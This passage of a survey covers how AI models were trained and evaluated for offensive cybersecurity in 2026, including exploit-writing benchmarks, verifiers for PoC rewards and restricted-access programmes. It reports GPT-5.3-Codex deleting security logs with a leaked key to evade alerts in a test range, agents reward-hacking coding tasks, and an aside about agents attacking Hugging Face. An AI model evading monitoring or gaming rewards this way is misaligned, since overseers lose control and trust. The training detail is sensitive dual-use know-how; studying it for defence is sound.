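Outsiders could check very little of this in April, because software makers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the flaws and Anthropic would not publish details of the others. Instead, it published cryptographic fingerprints of some unreleased reports. When Anthropic releases a report, anyone can use the fingerprint to confirm that the company had the document in April, but not that the flaw it describes is real.

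### The 32-step network

AISI, which had early access to the model, provided independent evidence. It had built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an attacker must complete 32 steps to go from reconnaissance to a full takeover. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. According to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level CTFs, which no model could solve before April 2025.

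Mythos Preview failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems. It got stuck in the office part of the network, so the attempt revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

AISI later tested a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved after more training. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten, but with only ten attempts each, the difference could be partly luck.

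These networks are easier to attack than a well-run company's because the attacker starts with access to the network, nobody defends it, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. AISI concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but AISI cannot say whether the model would succeed against good defences.

AISI's shorter tasks became too easy to measure the newest models. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of the tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 had revised this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. The longest task in the set takes a human expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even under a tight limit on compute.

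### How much of this was new

Some security specialists thought Anthropic was exaggerating, since GPT-5.5 scored about as well on several benchmarks and its release had caused no catastrophe. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, traces part of the disagreement to the two checkpoints. Some comparisons used the early one, which was about as capable as GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received the stronger one. On many of the benchmarks, scores were also too close to the maximum to show a difference.

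Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into an index. The stronger version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

The evidence for a jump in the ability to find flaws is weaker. Across 21 large organisations, the number of newly published high- and critical-severity flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, and a search on that scale with an older model might have found many of the same flaws. Mozilla had received 112 reports of Firefox flaws found by the older Opus 4.6, and all of them were real.

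The cURL networking tool is a more controlled case because its maintainers had reportedly already scanned the code with several AI tools before they tried Mythos Preview. The model found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. However, cURL is unusually well checked and may have had few flaws left to find. Mozilla was more impressed and compared Mythos Preview to elite security researchers, though it noted that the model had found no new class of flaw.

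Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a large advance in writing exploits, and that its advantages in discovery are probably fewer false alarms and better judgment of severity. Writing exploits also helps to rule out false alarms, because a working exploit shows that the flaw is real. Epoch AI's conclusion matches the OSS-Fuzz test, where the biggest differences were at the top of the scale. General models had already found zero-days before April 2026, as when Big Sleep found an unknown flaw in SQLite in 2024.

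### "We did not explicitly train"

Carlini and colleagues write that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attribute the abilities to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and argue that the same improvements that make a model better at repairing flaws also make it better at exploiting them. They also consider exploit writing mostly a mechanical process of combining known techniques. On this view, a model that learned the techniques in pre-training mainly needs to combine them persistently and accurately.

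If that is accurate, a model can have the capability in the last row of Zhuo's table without the training method listed there. Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-days with hardly any expert workflow and, according to its makers, no training aimed at security.

One could reply that general training on coding tasks is already training by acting, since the model edits and runs real programs and earns a reward when the tests pass. Anthropic has not described Mythos Preview's training in this detail, but OpenAI has described similar training for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, its model from November 2025. OpenAI trained it on real software engineering tasks, such as proposing changes to a project and reviewing code, and built it on a model trained to act in several other fields. Happe and colleagues describe Mythos Preview as specialised for long coding and agentic work.

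The image parser example supports this reply only in part. A programmer investigating an ordinary bug report also has to build a file that the parser accepts, run the program, read the error and revise the file. A model rewarded for fixing such bugs would learn nearly everything it needs to write a PoC. But ordinary software work seldom requires taking control of the program after the crash, and this is the skill at which Mythos Preview improved most. Either general skill carries over further than one would expect, or the model's training included more security work than the word "explicitly" suggests. A large collection of real programming tasks would probably contain some security fixes even if nobody selected them for that purpose.

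AISI estimates a doubling time of 4.7 months for security tasks, close to the 4.2 months it derives from METR's tests of software engineering. This is some evidence that the same general improvements drove progress in both. But both skills would also improve together if developers were adding security tasks to training while they improved everything else.

Earlier experiments with small models suggest the opposite. In the Cyber-Zero tests, models that other researchers had trained to repair software did worse on CTFs than a general model from the same family. Those models had learned a narrow task, and the largest had 32 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to a much larger model with broader training. Settling the question would require comparing two versions of the same large model, one trained with security tasks and one without. Anthropic's assessment does not include that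 comparison.

Given this reply, part of Zhuo's argument still holds. A model may well need to learn from its own attempts, as he and his co-authors expected, but those attempts may not have to be attacks. This matters a good deal for their recommendation, because a developer who avoids offensive training could still end up with a model that is good at offence.

### OpenAI's direct training

When OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex in December 2025, it said the model had stronger security skills than any it had released before, but rated it below "High", the level at which its rules require extra safeguards. OpenAI rates a model High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

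Two months later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) called it the first model the company had "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". It was also the first that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity, as a precaution and without definitive evidence that it met the standard. The announcement does not explain the training, which could have been RLVR on running programs or supervised fine-tuning on examples of flawed code. Only RLVR would clearly make GPT‑5.3‑Codex a trained agent in the sense of Zhuo's table. Later in the year, MiMo-V2.6 came with a much fuller description of its security tasks.

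The gain from this training is hard to see in the scores. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) compares the model with its predecessor and includes tests by Irregular, a company that evaluates the security skills of AI models.

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench, web flaws without a description | 87% | 90% |
| Irregular, finding and exploiting flaws | 75% | 72% |
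| Irregular, network attacks | 68% | 86% |
| Irregular, evading detection | 52% | 53% |
| OpenAI's cyber ranges, at least one success in 16 attempts | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 |

Scores barely changed on the tests closest to finding flaws but improved a lot on multi-step attacks. The system card also reports no material change on professional CTFs, although the announcement lists a rise on CTFs from 67.4% to 77.6%, presumably because it used different challenges or scoring. One explanation is that the direct training made little difference and most of the gains came from general improvements. Another is that the tests did not measure the skill OpenAI had trained. For example, the agents in CVE-Bench could not see the source code, so a model that had become better at reading code for flaws would have had little chance to use that skill. OpenAI also left out six of CVE-Bench's 40 tasks because of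 technical problems, and scores on the benchmark had little room to improve by then.

GPT-5.3-Codex also found flaws the testers had not planned. In two of the cyber ranges, it found a logging service that exposed secrets. In one, it had triggered too many alerts to be allowed to finish, so it used a key from the logs to delete them and then captured the flag. After OpenAI fixed the flaw, the model solved one of the two ranges as intended and failed the other.

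Later OpenAI documents focus more on who may use the models than on how the company trained them. GPT-5.4 Thinking was OpenAI's first general-purpose model with the safeguards for High cyber capability. In May, OpenAI released a version of GPT-5.5 called GPT-5.5-Cyber. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that the company "primarily trained [it] to be more permissive", so that it refuses fewer requests from approved professionals, and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every security test. Similarly, WhiteRabbitNeo answered more questions than plain Llama but had about the same knowledge. The OpenAI document doesn't mention whether GPT-5.5 received the direct training that GPT-5.3-Codex had.

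### Project Glasswing and restricted access

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general sale because it feared that attackers would use the model before software makers could fix the flaws it was finding. Under Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave the model to companies and groups that maintain widely used software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could search their own systems for flaws first. More than 40 other organisations received access. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. In June it added 150 organisations, bringing the total to about 200, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

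Finding a flaw helps defenders only after someone repairs it and users install the repair. Carlini's team showed how quickly an attacker could exploit a known flaw before then. They gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known memory flaws in the Linux kernel, and it chose 40 that looked exploitable. It then wrote working exploits for more than half of those. One of the more complicated exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000. The team says such work used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. Attackers can learn from every Glasswing repair where a flaw was, so organisations that update slowly could be worse off for a while. The team advises defenders to shorten the delay, for instance by turning on automatic updates.

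OpenAI opened its models to far more people. Anyone can use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Security professionals who verify their identity through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber get fewer refusals, for example when they ask for a PoC for a published flaw. GPT-5.5-Cyber is for a smaller group who run authorised attacks and pass closer checks. This approach gives access to small firms and individual researchers who were not Glasswing partners, but it depends more on detecting misuse by people who have passed the checks.

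Anthropic moved towards a similar arrangement over the year. In June it launched the same underlying model under two names. It described Claude Fable 5 as a Mythos-class model made safe for general use, and gave Glasswing members Mythos 5, which has some of the safeguards removed. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that when a Fable 5 user asks about cybersecurity, the system passes the question to an older model, Opus 4.8. The headline is a little misleading, since the system blocks access to the underlying model's cyber capabilities rather than removing them.

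Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview at security tasks. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long, multistage attacks, Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of runs, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8. In February, GPT-5.3-Codex had not solved any of the benchmark's challenges.

In October Anthropic replaced the fixed list of partners with an expanded Cyber Verification Program. Security teams apply for one of three levels of access, and Glasswing's members moved to a level called Specialized Access. Anthropic still limits the model to vetted organisations, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, its page for the version released in November 2026. The price has fallen by about two thirds since the spring, from $25 to $8 per million input tokens and from $125 to $40 per million output tokens, so a search like the one of OpenBSD should cost much less if it uses a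 similar number of tokens.

Restricting access works only while nobody else offers a comparable model without restrictions. Open models are the main concern because their developers cannot withdraw them or monitor their use. In 2025, AISI found that open models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity, and a later comparison found a smaller gap. However, AISI warns that this does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models at the level of Mythos Preview to become widely available within 6 to 12 months, between November 2026 and May 2027. Counting AISI's 2025 estimate of the lag from April 2026 gives October 2026 to February 2027.

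## Mid to late 2026, security tasks inside large-scale reinforcement learning

In October 2026 the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6, a pair of general models whose large-scale reinforcement learning included tasks that required triggering real software flaws. MiMo-V2.6-Pro has about a trillion parameters and uses 42 billion for each token, while MiMo-V2.6-Flash has 310 billion and uses 15 billion. The trained agents of 2025 had at most 32 billion parameters and were trained mainly on CTFs.

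According to *MiMo-V2.6*, Xiaomi's technical report, only 4% of the reinforcement-learning tasks concerned security, while 68% concerned programming and most of the rest concerned design and general tool use. Each training step used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each. That makes about 63 security tasks and 1,000 security attempts per step, or roughly 30,000 attempts over the 30 steps in Xiaomi's timeline. Muzsai's team had used about 8,000 much shorter attempts to train its cryptography model. Reinforcement learning cost $2.6 million for Pro and $0.9 million for Flash. If security attempts cost as much as the others, security accounted for around $100,000 of Pro's total.

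In every security task, the agent received a project's source code, a compiled copy of the program and a description of one past flaw, and had to write a PoC that triggered the flaw. Xiaomi regards this skill as the basis for exploit development and CTFs. It also chose the task because many examples exist. It counts tens of thousands of confirmed cases in OSS-Fuzz, presumably including ordinary bugs as well as vulnerabilities. The training algorithm was a version of GRPO that skipped groups in which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed.

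### Checking for the right crash

Xiaomi's verifier runs the agent's file and compares the sanitizer report with the original report of the flaw. Both the type of error and its location must match. Xiaomi defines the location as the innermost of the project's own functions running when the crash happened. In the image parser example, a file would earn the reward for making the copying function write past the end of its block, but not for crashing another part of the parser. The comparison is plain text matching, so it takes almost no computing and always gives the same verdict for the same two reports.

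The task description comes from the same report and names the error type and the function where the crash has to happen, so the agent and the verifier use the same definition of success. Xiaomi wrote the descriptions this way because it found many of CyberGym's machine-written ones too broad or wrong. The task is also much easier than finding a flaw, because the agent is told where to look.

Xiaomi rejected CyberGym's own check, in which a PoC must crash the program before the repair and not after it. If the repair was incomplete, a correct PoC still crashes the repaired version and fails the check. Differences between the two versions that are unrelated to the flaw can also change the result. *Mastermind* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) reports three tasks, in a set of 200, that may have such a problem, because CyberGym's own solutions crashed the program both before and after the repair.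 In training, a task that rejects every correct answer mostly wastes attempts, since GRPO learns nothing from a group of failures. Accepting a wrong crash does more harm, because training then reinforces it.

A before-and-after check works better when the flaw is the only difference between the two versions. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (*CyberForge*, 2026) inserted new flaws into working C and C++ projects, keeping a flaw only if the project's own tests still passed and a PoC triggered it in the altered version but not in the original. This produced 1,034 flaws in 80 projects. Some imitate past flaws, but none can be an exact copy of a CyberGym test question. The team has so far used the collection to teach repair. Fine-tuning a 31-billion-parameter model on successful attempts raised its score on a repair benchmark from 58.0% to 72.7%.

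Xiaomi also rejected a language-model judge as a verifier because it could give different verdicts on the same PoC. In *SEC-bench Pro*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about benchmarks. Their language-model judge reads the results of running each PoC on the vulnerable, patched and latest versions of a program. Of the PoCs it accepted, 99.1% were correct, and it accepted 97.2% of all correct PoCs. The rule-based checks they studied accepted some incorrect PoCs and rejected some correct ones, partly because a strong agent may trigger the right vulnerability by a route that the patch did not cover. On 58 ExploitGym attempts, Wang and colleagues found that one language-model judge agreed with human experts on all 58 and another on 56.

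These findings are compatible with Xiaomi's choice. A benchmark grades each attempt once, and people can review doubtful cases. Training grades thousands of attempts and reinforces those that pass, so a model can learn to exploit even a rare grading error.

Judges are even less reliable when nobody runs the code. In *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Chen, Li and colleagues at Cisco (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to draft exploits from public information about a flaw. Another language model graded the drafts on eight criteria, and the grades improved by more than 42.5%. These grades measure how good the drafts look to a reader, so they are weak evidence that more of the exploits would work.

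Xiaomi's rule has gaps too. If one function contains two errors of the same type, a PoC for either would pass. Comparing more of the chain of function calls would separate some of these cases. To count distinct crashes, *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) distinguishes them by the sanitizer, the error type and the top three functions in the chain. As a training reward, though, that rule would reject a correct PoC that reached the flaw through a different function.

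### Limiting reward hacking

Xiaomi's published examples of reward hacking all come from programming tasks. When asked to fix a bug in an old version of a software package, some agents installed a newer version and copied the fix, or looked up the original discussion of the bug. The tests passed even though the agents had not worked out the fix themselves.

Xiaomi tried to prevent this at several points. Before reinforcement learning, it trained the model on examples of recognising such a shortcut in its own reasoning and returning to the task. Xiaomi also disconnected the programming environments from the network and deleted later changes from the project histories, along with logs and caches that might reveal an answer. A separate "hack agent" then searched the environments for remaining shortcuts. It found many that nobody had noticed in earlier training, and Xiaomi repeated the cleaning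 and the search until the agent found no more.

During the run, Xiaomi regularly audited trajectories. On most programming tasks, a grading model also compared the attempts in each group and cancelled the reward for any confirmed cheating. Confirmed cases stayed below 2% of trajectories throughout, not counting any the audits missed.

Xiaomi gives no separate figure for security tasks, where agents probably had fewer chances to cheat. The verifier runs the submitted file, so a false claim of success earns no reward. Each task also starts from a recorded crash, so it should have a solution, unlike the ExploitGym tasks that OpenAI's agents were stuck on before they attacked Hugging Face. Xiaomi supplies the source code as it stood when the flaw was reported. This should exclude tests added with the fix, which are one place an agent could find a stored copy of the crashing file.

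### Scores before and after

Xiaomi compared the new models with the previous-generation MiMo-V2.5-Pro and three closed models. CyberGym and SEC-bench Pro require a PoC, while ExploitBench and ExploitGym measure exploitation. All scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | MiMo-V2.6-Flash | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 40.0 | 95.1 | 94.0 | – | – | – |
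| SEC-bench Pro | 17.7 | 47.5 | 66.3 | – | 79.1 | – |
| ExploitBench | 16.6 | 25.3 | 47.9 | 70.0 | 78.5 | 78.0 |
| ExploitGym | 0.2 | 6.0 | 17.8 | 22.1 | 30.3 | 28.4 |

SEC-bench Pro is the harder of the two PoC tests. It covers 344 past flaws in the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox and in the Linux kernel, programs with millions of lines of code. On CyberGym, agents write an input file for a ready-made test program, while on SEC-bench Pro they have to write a program that drives the browser engine or kernel into the faulty state. In May, GPT-5.5 solved 58% of the tasks, while GLM-5, an open model, solved 13 of the 344 (about 4%). V2.6-Pro's 66.3% is a strong result by comparison.

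Xiaomi's 17.8% on ExploitGym is about 160 of the 898 flaws, slightly more than the 157 that Mythos Preview exploited in May. The comparison is fair only if Xiaomi used the same two-hour limit, because Mythos Preview was still producing new exploits well after the second hour when Wang and colleagues gave it six hours per flaw.

The closed models stayed ahead on every test Xiaomi ran. It is unclear what the Fable 5 scores represent, since Anthropic's system normally passes cybersecurity requests to an older model.

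### From triggering to exploiting

The security tasks that Xiaomi describes reward PoCs that trigger flaws, but never working exploits. Flash and Pro went through the same kind of training and score almost the same on CyberGym, which tests triggering flaws, but Pro exploited three times as many flaws on ExploitGym. So exploitation seems to depend heavily on something besides skill at triggering flaws, perhaps the size of the model.

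Both models score above 90% in that comparison, which can hide a real difference between them. On SEC-bench Pro, where neither model is near the maximum, Pro leads by 66.3% to 47.5%. Pro is evidently also better at triggering flaws when they are hard enough, though its lead there is much smaller than its lead in exploitation.

ExploitBench gives a more detailed picture. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, divided the 16 capabilities it checks into five tiers. From easiest to hardest, they are:

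- running the flawed code (two capabilities)
- triggering the flaw (three)
- controlling memory inside the engine's sandbox (four)
- reading and writing memory outside it (five)
- taking over what the program does next (two)

To test control over memory, the benchmark uses random values that change each time, so an agent cannot pass by printing an expected answer. Unlike ExploitGym, it gives the agent no PoC to start from.

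In May, the eight public models that Lee and Brumley tested routinely triggered crashes, but only GPT-5.5 escaped the sandbox, on one of the 41 flaws. Mythos Preview reached full code execution on 18 flaws in the benchmark's plain scaffold. (Anthropic's figure of 21 presumably includes runs with other scaffolds.) An agent that triggered every flaw but got no further would score 31%, for five of the 16 capabilities. If Xiaomi's scores are simple averages, V2.5-Pro and Flash could have earned theirs by triggering flaws alone, but V2.6-Pro must have gained some control over memory for at least ten of the 41 flaws to average 47.9%.

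Flash also did better than V2.5-Pro on both exploitation tests, so the whole new generation improved at a skill that its security tasks did not reward. Some of the improvement may have carried over from practice with PoCs. General progress could also explain it, since Mythos Preview had already improved greatly at exploitation with, according to Anthropic, no explicit security training.

An exploit that succeeds on ExploitGym may not work on a protected system. When Wang and colleagues repeated the successful attempts with the standard defences switched on, 45 of Mythos Preview's 157 exploits and 21 of GPT-5.5's 120 still worked.

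### How much the security tasks contributed

Much else changed between V2.5-Pro and V2.6-Pro. The score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, rose from 19.0 to 71.9. V2.6-Pro already scored 58.4 when reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training account for most of that gain. Xiaomi doesn't report the model's scores on the public security benchmarks at that point. After reinforcement learning, Xiaomi also trained the models to match several specialised teacher models, and the table shows scores from after that stage.

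Scores on MiMo Cyber Bench, Xiaomi's own security benchmark, rose during reinforcement learning. The security tasks probably helped, but they made up only 4% of the tasks in that run, and practice at programming may have helped too. The full increase, from 0.0 for V2.5-Pro to 80.2 for V2.6-Pro, is hard to interpret because V2.5-Pro reproduces 40% of CyberGym's flaws and should manage at least a few on a similar test. The zero may come from how Xiaomi chose the tasks or from how the older model presented its answers.

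The CyberGym scores need the most caution because Xiaomi corrected environments it considered faulty, using the method it had developed for training. If it applied the whole method, agents also had the compiled program and an exact description of the crash, neither of which the original benchmark provides. The 94.0% is therefore not comparable with CyberGym scores from elsewhere. The 40.0% for V2.5-Pro presumably also comes from the corrected version. If so, the gain between generations is still meaningful.

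The model may also have practised on some of CyberGym's flaws, because Xiaomi's training tasks and CyberGym both draw on OSS-Fuzz and Xiaomi describes no step to keep them apart. ExploitGym could be affected too, because its 520 flaws in ordinary programs come mainly from CyberGym's collection, but the effect should be smaller because every agent receives a working PoC. SEC-bench Pro takes its flaws from browser bug trackers and collections of kernel bugs, so the model's rise from 17.7% to 66.3% on that benchmark is better evidence of a real improvement.

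No experiment compares versions of Pro or Flash trained with and without the security tasks. The closest evidence comes from a much smaller model that Xiaomi released for other researchers, along with around 7,000 training tasks, about 1,000 of them on reproducing flaws. The starting point was Qwen3.5-9B, which solved 5.7% of a reduced version of MiMo Cyber Bench. Fine-tuning on material generated by MiMo, about 14% of it on security, raised the score to 31.3%. Reinforcement learning on the security tasks alone then raised it to 47.0%.

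So the tasks teach a model to reproduce flaws, at least flaws similar to those it practised on. Xiaomi reports no exploitation score for this model, but the model, tasks and training software are all public, so other researchers could measure whether exploitation improves too. The release would also help someone who wanted to train a model to carry out attacks.

### Training for privilege escalation

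Smaller studies controlled their experiments more tightly. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, first published in March 2026, Normann, Happe and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to gain full control of a Linux machine from an ordinary account. They wanted an agent that organisations could run on their own hardware, so sensitive data would not have to leave it.

Ten generators produced practice machines, each with one kind of weakness and its own random usernames, passwords and file locations. The team excluded any of these details that appeared in the 12 test machines and checked the training records for leaks. The model first learned from 2,000 successful attempts by a larger open model, then from its own attempts through RLVR. Each version tried every test machine ten times, with up to 20 rounds of commands counting towards the main score.

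| Model | Successful attempts, of 120 |
|---|---|
| Before training | 49 (40.8%) |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 95 (79.2%) |
| After RLVR | 112 (93.3%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7, for comparison | 120 (100%) |

Training the small model cost an estimated $121, after which each success cost about 1/83 as much as with Claude. With a limit of five rounds, the small model scored 78.3% and Claude scored 66.7%.

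All eight failures came in ten attempts on one machine, where the way in was through Docker, a program for running isolated containers. The team had deliberately left this kind of weakness out of training. The model usually gained full control inside a container but did not get from there to the machine itself. Gemma 4 31B, a larger model without the training, succeeded in all ten attempts. Training made the small model reliable at variations of the tasks it had practised, but the unfamiliar case depended more on general knowledge. If the same is true of larger models, training them on a thousand more PoC tasks might do little to improve their exploitation.

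The study also helps answer a question that CTF-Dojo left open, whether giving hints to a teacher model produces better training examples or only more of them. When the number of examples was equal and the teacher's full reasoning was kept, a student trained on unaided attempts succeeded on 73.2% of new practice machines, compared with 65.2% for one trained on attempts where the teacher had seen the solution. Unaided attempts include the searching and recovery that the student will need. The advantage disappeared when the team shortened the reasoning.

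A bonus for finishing in fewer rounds eventually made agents less successful on new practice machines. Their success rate peaked at 90% but fell to 75% by the end of training, compared with 83% for a model rewarded only for success. The agents had started trying familiar tricks before looking for evidence that they would work. Success on the training machines stayed high, so the problem would have been easy to miss without separate test machines.

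### Training only the planner

In July, Du and colleagues trained a planning model that doesn't interact with the target itself. In their system, Mastermind, the planner writes a short strategy for a CyberGym task, covering where to look, what kind of file to build and how to test it. A second model with fixed weights carries out the strategy, and notes on each failure go into the next plan. An attempt takes minutes and can use more than a million tokens, but a strategy is typically about a thousand tokens long, so training on strategies alone takes far less compute.

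The planner practised on 260 tasks and received partial rewards for progress. Most of the reward is log(1 + r), where r rises from 0 for no progress to 8 for a wrong crash and 12 for the right one. Because of the logarithm, a wrong crash earns 2.20 and the right one 2.57, so a planner could get 86% of the main reward without solving a task. Training does not seem to have led the planner to stop at wrong crashes. Across 600 test results with three acting models, wrong crashes fell from 62 with the untrained planner to 35 with the trained one, and full successes rose from 352 to 431. GRPO compares attempts within a group, which may be why a small difference in reward was enough to favour the right crash.

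The table shows the share of 200 other CyberGym tasks solved, with up to eight attempts at each.

| Acting model | Independent attempts | Attempts with notes, no planner | Untrained planner | Trained planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 42.5% | 53.0% | 45.0% | 60.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 54.5% | 67.0% | 58.5% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.0% | 77.0% | 72.5% | 84.5% |

The planner trained with only GPT-5.4 mini as the acting model, but it also helped the other two acting models. The gain over keeping notes was only 4 to 7.5 percentage points, and one pass through the training tasks took 4,160 attempts. The training and test tasks were different but may come from the same projects, so some of what the planner learned could be specific to those projects.

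Mastermind doesn't fit neatly into the three-stage table. Du's team trained the planner on attempts at security tasks but gave no such training to the model that runs the commands, which depends on a scaffold much as VulnBot did.

### Rewarding evidence as well as the verdict

A verifier that runs a program cannot help when the task is to read code and decide whether it is vulnerable. Training for this task has to reward the answer itself, which a model can get right by guessing yes or no. In *Graph Is the Verifier*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to reward the investigation too. Their July system, VulAgentRL, is a 7-billion-parameter model that can query a map of the whole program, showing which functions call each other and how data moves between them. The model needs this map because whether a function is vulnerable often depends on code outside it. In a sample of 138 vulnerable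 functions, Claude Opus 4.8 judged that 99 could not be classified correctly from their own code.

At the end of an attempt, the model gives a verdict, names the type of weakness and cites the points on the map that support its answer. Its reward is:

R = 0.6V + 0.2E + 0.2T

V is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. E measures how much the cited points overlap with those cited by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7. Every point on the map has a fixed number, so a program can compare the citations exactly. T gives full credit for the right type of weakness and half credit for a closely related one.

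Li and colleagues added the parts of the reward one at a time and tested each version on pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions from projects not in the training data.

| Training | Pairs judged correctly | Queries per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.4% | 7.6 |
| Plus reward for the verdict | 27.7% | 5.6 |
| Plus reward for the type | 28.9% | 4.6 |
| Plus reward for the evidence | 37.8% | 4.3 |

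Rewarding only the verdict helped very little. The model trained this way called both functions vulnerable in 31.7% of pairs, compared with 19.0% for the full version. It still made 5.6 queries per attempt, more than the full version, so it was gathering evidence but apparently using it poorly. Li and colleagues therefore go beyond their numbers when they describe the result as prediction without evidence. Only the model from a separate run that skipped supervised fine-tuning made no queries at all, which left reinforcement learning with no examples of querying to reward.

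The full version of VulAgentRL judged 37.8% of pairs correctly, compared with 27.3% for Claude Opus 4.7, but Claude saw only the function and could not query the map. VulAgentRL still got most pairs wrong. Its reward for evidence may also limit it in some cases, because a model that finds a valid reason its teacher overlooked gets a lower reward than one that repeats the teacher's citations.
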